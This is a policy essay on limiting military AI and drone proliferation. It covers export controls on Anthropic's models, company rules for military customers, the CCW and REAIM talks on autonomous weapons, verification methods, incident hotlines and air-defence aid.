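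Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter, which let approved organisations use Mythos again without a licence. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of June after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Access to Fable resumed on 1 July, after users had been without it for up to 19 days. The official in charge of export controls later told Congress that other government agencies had not reviewed the order and were not legally required to (S&P Global, 2026).

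The legal basis is also uncertain. Foreigners could use Fable without its weights leaving the United States, so the order treated access to a running model as an export. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog questions whether a company exports anything when it answers a foreign user's question. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, American regulators had not generally considered this an export before.

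An order to cut off access to a closed AI model would disrupt planning the most, because a staff that plans with the model needs it every day. It would disrupt logistics less, because programs the model has already written would keep working. The same is true of much drone software.

The order showed that Washington can cut off access within days, but not that doing so keeps a capability from spreading. A foreign planning staff could have switched to an open-weight model with little loss of quality on a task like MA-Bench's. Supporters can reply that such orders are meant for abilities in which closed models are well ahead, such as cyber attacks, and that even a short delay gives defenders time to fix their software. This argument has some force for cyber attacks, but much less for routing lorries or drafting a mission analysis.

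A ban on publishing weights would deal with open-weight models directly, but it would have to include China, whose companies publish the best ones, and it could not recall the copies that people already have. An agreement to withhold only the most dangerous future models would be more realistic. It would mainly affect planning and cyber attacks, because existing models are good enough for much of logistics and drone guidance.

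### AI companies' rules for military users

Companies can also decide for themselves who may use their closed models and for what. They refuse some requests, filter some answers and can close the accounts of customers who break their rules. These measures hinder legitimate users too, including staff officers and drone makers.

GovAI proposes that American AI companies let vetted defence firms use their best coding tools with fewer safeguards. It also suggests that the AI companies develop models that need less computing power and sell them to the military. It argues that American forces may otherwise have to choose between less reliable American models and Chinese ones that could contain serious vulnerabilities. It also says the companies should closely monitor whether American adversaries are using their coding tools to develop drones.

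The case against the proposal is that better tools would speed up the development of autonomous weapons before anyone has shown that they can reliably tell a soldier from a civilian. GovAI considers this concern valid but wants companies to weigh it against the risks of refusing to help. Refusing could make the weapons more dangerous to civilians if the military would build the same ones anyway with worse models, but it would gain time for testing if the military would wait. The spread of autonomous drones in Ukraine suggests that armies at war do not wait long, though an army at peace might.

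A company can accept some of this work and refuse the rest. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem*, Horowitz and Kahn argue that regulators should ask how autonomous a weapon is rather than whether it is autonomous. A company could apply the same idea by helping with software that keeps a drone on a target a person has chosen, while refusing to help with software that chooses targets. Engineers could still reuse some of the tracking code to choose targets, since both tasks require recognising objects in video.

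Models made for drones carry an extra risk, because an enemy could recover the weights from a crashed drone. Letting vetted firms use an AI coding tool is safer in this respect, because the weights stay in the AI company's data centre and only the finished program is used in battle.

Adversaries are hard to detect among an AI company's customers. Suppose that 100 of the million customers who use a company's AI for coding are secretly building drones for a hostile army. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else will flag 90 hostile customers and about 1,000 innocent ones. Staff would then have to investigate them all, and a customer who says the code is for a crop-spraying drone may well be telling the truth. Checking customers before giving them wider access avoids some of this difficulty, because the company starts with a short list of known firms.

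GovAI addresses its advice to the American military and American companies. If only American defence firms qualified for wider access, the strongest military would get better tools and smaller powers would not. A Ukrainian drone maker might benefit more than a large American one, since it has fewer engineers and its country is already at war. Giving it access would require the AI company, or a government, to vet firms in a country where Russian intelligence is active.

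A supplier may be unable to maintain its rules on military use if its own government objects. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September 2026 (The Next Web, "Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case", October 2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in November that another federal court had found a parallel designation unconstitutional, so the law is not settled. Even so, other governments have reason to doubt that a company will keep its promises about military use under pressure from Washington.

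### The cost to states defending themselves

A restriction that applies equally to both sides in a war can still hurt one more than the other. A state that plans an attack can stockpile chips and motors beforehand, while its victim may need to buy them after the war starts. The United Nations arms embargo imposed on Yugoslavia in 1991 hurt the Bosnian government more than it hurt Serb forces. Serb forces had inherited most of the Yugoslav army's weapons, while the Bosnian government had few and could not legally import more.

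Ukraine has already suffered some of these effects. Kuramitsu cites a Reuters report that the United States had not sold or donated large drones to Ukraine for fear that Russia would capture their technology. China's restrictions make Ukraine's small drones more expensive. The order against Anthropic targeted cyber risks, but a Ukrainian team that relied on Fable would have lost it for up to 19 days. That is nearly a quarter of the 12 weeks that the two armies have often taken to adapt to each other's innovations.

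States that are not at war also respond to the possibility of losing access. Cromer (2026) writes on the website Just Security that unpredictable American controls are leading India to hedge against relying on American technology. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

Woodward and Rogoyski see a precedent in satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and afterwards could still deny access to it in a crisis. Europe and China built their own systems, and Russia revived an old one, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Many receivers now use several systems at once, so switching off GPS would do much less to stop a drone. Repeated use of export controls on AI models could weaken American leverage in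 the same way, although building a competitive model may be harder for most countries than launching satellites was for Europe.

Restrictions aimed at a particular aggressor do less harm to defenders than restrictions on a whole technology. The sanctions on Russia leave Ukraine free to buy Jetsons, but a worldwide licence requirement would make it wait for approval. Targeted sanctions are also easier to evade, because the target can buy through resellers in any country outside them. To limit this, governments have to check resellers in third countries, as under the November rule for data-centre chips, and accept some delay for honest buyers there. These checks and delays may be justified for a few hundred advanced chips, which are expensive and fairly easy to trace, but they are much harder to justify for small computers and motors that a country under attack needs by the thousand.

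## Agreements on use, verification and help for defenders

Governments can also try to agree on how armies use AI, regardless of who owns it. So far, the texts that cover logistics and planning software are not binding, and the talks that might produce binding rules deal only with weapons.

### Declarations on military AI

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023. More than 50 states have endorsed it, but China and Russia have not. It lists good practices, such as legal reviews, realistic testing, training for users and a way to switch off a system that misbehaves, but states face no penalty for ignoring them. It covers weapons, decision-support systems and even payroll software, so it applies to systems that forecast demand for shells as well as those that draft battle plans.

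The same year, the Netherlands began a separate series of summits called Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). Horowitz and Kahn's *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* reports that about 60 countries endorsed the text of each of the first two summits. Only 35 endorsed the text of the third, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, and neither the United States nor China was among them. More countries signed later, and an undated list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, has 45 names. Ukraine, Turkey and Pakistan are on it, but India, Brazil, South Africa and Israel are not.

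*Pathways to Action* (REAIM, 2026) concerns AI "in the military domain" and mentions better-informed decision-making as a benefit, so it clearly includes planning software. The phrase "in the military domain" is broad enough to include logistics software too.

Horowitz and Kahn blame the drop in support largely on the Trump administration's disruption of American alliances. Countries that are unsure of their relationship with the United States hesitate to sign principles it might oppose. Horowitz and Kahn want middle powers to run the summits regardless, and to take over some of the training and advice that the United States used to organise under the Political Declaration. This could work well for logistics, because a country can reduce the main dangers there, bad data and untested forecasts, without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

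The United Nations General Assembly has addressed both lethal autonomous weapons and other military AI, but its resolutions are only recommendations. In December 2024 it asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views on military AI, particularly on uses other than lethal autonomous weapons. On 29 October 2026 its disarmament committee voted on those weapons alone. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that 163 countries voted to call for negotiations on an "instrument", which can mean either a treaty or a voluntary text. Nine abstained, and the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against.

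### The talks on autonomous weapons

Those negotiations would take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement to which states add a separate protocol for each type of weapon. It has 128 parties, but they do not include Iran, one of the main suppliers of attack drones.

On 4 September 2026 the convention's expert group finally agreed on what a lethal autonomous weapon is. 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), a Japanese news report based on the conference documents, describes it as a weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without its operator's intervention. The definition excludes weapons for which the person planning or carrying out the attack decides the specific target and timing.

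Logistics and planning software is therefore outside the talks, even if it recommends hundreds of targets a day to officers who approve them. Terminal guidance towards a target the pilot has picked, which is the most common use of AI on attack drones, also seems to be outside them. The Russian drone that crashed in Zaporizhzhia is a harder case. Russia could argue that the specific target was the petrol station its operators chose, and Ukraine could argue that it was the propane tanks the drone's software chose.

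The experts also agreed that armies should use these weapons under a responsible human chain of command, limit the types of target and the area and duration of an attack, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They agreed that responsibility cannot pass to a machine. To reach consensus, however, the group dropped requirements that the weapons be reliable and predictable and that investigators be able to trace what the weapons did.

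The CCW's review conference met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what the group should do next. The proposals differed in how much time they allowed and in whether the result would be binding:

| Proposal | Result | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
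| The Peruvian chair of the committee on autonomous weapons | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted by the conference | Instrument of undecided status | 2028 | 10 a year |

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the last night of the talks. At about two in the morning, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed. Løvold, who plainly favours a treaty, calls the outcome a "non-committal process".

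The conference did make some progress. The group's old mandate was only to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). It now has to write the instrument itself and recommend whether it should be binding. The Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward" (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). But the group works by consensus, so any state can block that recommendation in 2028.

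The dispute is mainly about whether the existing laws of war are enough. Nobody at the Geneva talks denies that these laws apply, and they already forbid indiscriminate attacks. The United States argued that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits, that states can revise a voluntary text as technology changes, and that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians. Russia wants each state to decide for itself how people control autonomous weapons.

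The other side replies that general principles give commanders too little guidance. Suppose one drone searches a trench for a minute before attacking, and another searches a town for six hours. The second drone's commander has much less idea of who will be in view when it strikes, but existing law sets no limit on how long or how widely a drone may search. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), also raises the problem of users who do not know who or what their weapon will hit. The ICRC wants a protocol that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and restricts the rest.

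States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states left the landmine treaty in the winter of 2025–26 because they feared Russia. A smaller power would have the same reason to leave a treaty on autonomous weapons if it faced a stronger neighbour that had not joined.

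### What smaller powers ask for

Many smaller powers want binding limits on autonomous weapons. The best record of their views is the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial, automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026. Brazil, Mexico, Panama, the Philippines, Cuba and South Africa asked for negotiations to begin. Speakers also recalled two joint statements from the week before in favour of negotiations, one by Algeria for the convention's African members and one by Brazil for 47 states. The Philippines objected to leaving the issue mainly to "the great military powers". Panama suggested that the group should meet for at most five days a year if it was only going to repeat old discussions.

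Smaller powers with more advanced weapons industries were often more cautious. India wanted more time for deliberation and a framework that would not impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and pointed out that states "inhabit different security realities". South Korea wanted every major power involved. Singapore shared the hope for binding rules but argued that a treaty would hardly be effective without the states best able to build these weapons. Israel was content to continue the discussions. Relative size therefore does not predict a country's position very well. A state that makes drones, or expects to need them, has more to lose from a ban than one that mainly fears the drones of other states.

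Hardly anyone at the meeting asked for access to technology. India came closest among the governments, and an Egyptian human rights group, Maat for Peace, called for technology transfer to developing countries to prevent a monopoly. The lack of requests may reflect the forum more than what governments want, since diplomats who discuss the laws of war in Geneva do not usually negotiate purchases there.

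Gupta, writing in a personal capacity, describes what a demand for access might include. She wants contracts to bar AI suppliers from unilaterally withdrawing a service during a conflict and to require them to disclose any important change to a model. She also wants states to disclose where the hardware, models and data in their military AI come from. Companies, she proposes, should keep military and civilian computing physically separate, so that an enemy has less excuse to bomb the civilian part.

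Limits and access are compatible in principle, because a country can accept a ban on software that selects human targets and still want a dependable supply of software for planning and repairs. But Gupta's rule on withdrawal would protect an aggressor as much as its victim. If both sides in a border war used the same cloud company, the company would have to keep serving the attacker. A narrower rule could let suppliers withdraw only after giving notice, and only on grounds agreed beforehand, such as a ruling by an independent panel. However, the panel might take months to decide, and the course of a war can change within weeks.

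### Checks on training runs

Agreements work better if each side can check whether the other is complying, which is much easier for the training of very large AI models than for drone software.

A large training run needs thousands of chips in one or more data centres, which inspectors can visit. Scher's catalogue of 28 ways to verify limits on AI research includes monitoring how declared chips are used and restricting them to approved models. He also suggests stationing inspectors permanently at the leading AI companies, as the United States has done at its nuclear power plants since 1978. Some of the mechanisms are not yet ready to use.

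An AI program might ease the old problem that thorough inspections also expose secrets. It could read all of a company's code and report to the inspectors only whether it had found a violation. The inspectors would need to be sure that the program had seen all the code and that nobody had tricked it, which Scher acknowledges is difficult.

Inspectors can also get evidence from people. Scher estimates that at most tens of thousands of researchers can advance the best models, so inspectors could realistically interview many of them. But far more people could adapt a free image-recognition program for a drone, perhaps a good part of the world's tens of millions of software engineers and chip workers. Scher also proposes paying whistleblowers. An American programme for reporting financial crime gives informants 10–30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

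A legal right to inspect is not enough if states are unwilling to use it. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse, but no member has ever done so.

A government would learn little from any of this about whether a neighbour had put target-selection software on its drones, since a small computer is enough to run it.

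### Checks on software inside a drone

Software that attacks on its own may differ from software that requires human approval by only a single step, in which the program pauses until a person confirms the target. A programmer can remove that step in minutes.

Suppose two countries agree to keep the confirmation step and let each other's inspectors examine their drones. Each country first gives the other a digital fingerprint of its approved software, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program. Inspectors then pick drones at random and compare fingerprints. As with test flights, 299 checks give a 95% chance of finding forbidden software if 1% of a large fleet carries it. These checks are quite practical and reveal little about how the software works, but they show only what was on the drones that day. The owner could install the forbidden version from a memory card after the inspectors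 left, or keep a second, undeclared fleet.

A drone's hardware occasionally shows whether an operator was controlling it. An operator could not have controlled Russia's V2U, for example. Most drones have a radio link, but its presence does not prove that anyone was using it.

Fujimoto and Benz want rivals to agree on which parts of a military AI system they can share for inspection, including weights, code, training data and logs. They also propose limits on the computing power used for military AI. Such limits would be easier to verify than limits on behaviour and would not restrict civilian AI. The proposal depends on computing power tracking danger more closely in military systems than in AI generally, a hypothesis they say still needs testing. Cheap drones are evidence against that hypothesis, since a program small enough to run on a $250 computer can already pick a target on its own.

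Fujimoto and Benz compare military AI to biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. Biological research is hard to verify because many private companies and laboratories do it, the skills have spread around the world, and most of the research has peaceful uses. Fujimoto and Benz expect military AI to be even harder to verify, because software is intangible and changes quickly.

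Logs are more promising, because they can show after an attack who approved what. A drone could record the image it matched, the time and the last human command, and send the record back before impact if it has a link. This would let a government investigate its own forces or answer an accusation. But an enemy would suspect that someone had edited the file, unless the drone had sent a cryptographic fingerprint of each record to a neutral body at the time. A rule on traceability would have encouraged armies to keep such logs, so its removal from the expert group's text is a loss.

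Planning software is the hardest to check, since inspectors would need access to a general staff's computers. Some states have still made promises about it. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can verify that the other is keeping the promise, but both have their own reasons to keep it.

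### Hotlines and shared tests

Where verification fails, governments can still take confidence-building measures, which reduce the danger of war through openness and contact instead of limits on weapons. Fujimoto and Benz think that the time may not be right for formal arms control on AI, but that these measures could begin now.

A hotline for incidents is the easiest measure to set up. If a drone loses its way and explodes across a border, the country it hits has to decide quickly whether this was an attack. In September 2025 Russian drones entered Poland, and Poland's military confirmed that Belarus had warned it some were coming. The warning helped Poland's air defences, but it did not persuade the Polish government that the intrusion was an accident.

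AI makes such explanations harder to believe. Fujimoto and Benz point out that a government may be unable to say why its system failed or to guarantee that it will not fail again. They argue that, before deploying autonomous weapons, states should therefore agree on how to communicate about AI failures. An agreement could specify who calls whom, within how many minutes, and what evidence must be sent afterwards. A state could still abuse it by calling a deliberate strike a malfunction. That excuse would become less convincing after the second or third time, particularly if the agreement obliged the state to ground that type of drone until it had found the fault.

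Shared testing standards would help smaller powers, since many will buy guidance modules that they cannot properly evaluate. A standard test might fly a drone over a mixture of military lorries, ambulances, wrecks and decoys, with and without jamming, and count how many of each it tried to attack. Buyers could then compare products, and manufacturers would find it harder to sell software that had been trained and tested only in clear weather.

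Published results would teach an enemy which decoys work, but countries could share the method and keep their own scores secret. Some states that disagree about a treaty might accept this. At the September meeting, the United States proposed voluntary exchanges on how states apply the laws of war to autonomous weapons, and India wanted the group to compare national practices. Standards could also cover logistics and planning software, for example by requiring a forecasting program to beat a simple average on a country's own past orders before the army relies on it.

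### Conditions on arms sales

A seller can attach conditions to a drone sale even without a treaty. It can require a person to confirm each target, insist on logs, train the crews, and stop supplying parts if the buyer bombs markets and clinics. The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 obliges its members to refuse sales that carry an overriding risk of serious violations of the laws of war. The treaty's list includes aircraft, missiles and other weapons, but not planning software.

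These conditions are most effective when the buyer still needs the seller after the sale, for crews, software updates or satellite links. A government that has bought 10,000 simple quadcopters can ignore the conditions. Competition weakens them further, as Turkey's sales in Africa show. If Turkey, China and the United Arab Emirates all adopted the same few rules, buyers would have fewer alternatives, but each of the three would gain sales by refusing.

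The seller's leverage comes from the buyer's dependence, which is what Gupta objects to. A supplier that can disable a drone to protect civilians could also do so to win a trade dispute. Writing the conditions and the grounds for suspension into the contract would at least make it harder to disguise trade pressure as civilian protection.

### Air defence and electronic warfare

Calcara and colleagues found that drones succeed mostly against weak defences, so they recommend that governments worried about the spread of drones help threatened states with air defence and electronic warfare. A single willing donor can provide such help, whereas export controls require every supplier to cooperate.

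It can also achieve a great deal with a small improvement. If an attacker launches $N$ drones and the defender stops a share $p$ of them, the number that get through is

$$L = N(1-p)$$

If an attacker launches 1,000 drones and the defender stops 80%, 200 get through. Stopping 90% cuts this to 100, the same effect as depriving the attacker of half its drones. Sanctions rarely reduce drone production by that much. A defender that already stops 94%, the rate Ukraine reported for two days in May 2026, needs to reach only 97% to halve the number that get through. But the last few percentage points are probably the hardest to gain, and the attacker can respond by launching more drones.

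Donors would do better to supply cheap interceptors, guns, radars and jammers for most targets and keep scarce Patriots for ballistic missiles. Crews also need training and a steady supply of ammunition, which a single delivery does not provide.

The main objection is that defensive aid also spreads know-how. A crew that can hit a Shahed in flight with an interceptor drone has learned most of what it needs to hit a lorry, and software that tracks aircraft can also track vehicles. Engineers who study jammers learn how to build drones that resist them. Good air defences can also cover an offensive, as Turkey's did in Libya. An enemy may capture the equipment, and recipients may share what they learn, as Ukrainian trainers have reportedly done with rebels in Mali.

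Most of the knowledge that air-defence aid might spread is already widespread. Armed groups in the Sahel fly FPV drones without having taken a Western air-defence course, and a country under attack will build or buy drones whether or not it gets help shooting them down. Refusing aid would therefore deny it the defence without preventing much proliferation. Donors can also choose equipment that is hard to use for attack. Anti-aircraft guns, fixed radars and microphones that detect engine noise are of little use for hitting a town 500 km away.

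This reply is convincing for guns and sensors but much less so for interceptor drones, which are the cheapest defence against a Shahed. A donor could keep the tracking software encrypted and update it only for recipients that use the interceptors only for defence, but those recipients would then depend on the donor in the middle of a war. For a state already under bombardment, the benefit of interceptors clearly outweighs the risk. Guns and radars would be a wiser gift to a state that faces no drones yet and has a record of arming militias.

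As donors distribute more jammers, attackers have more reason to buy drones with onboard autonomy, which most governments at the Geneva talks want to limit. Threatened states will still want jammers, since most drones can be jammed today, but they will also need guns and interceptors that work however a drone is guided.
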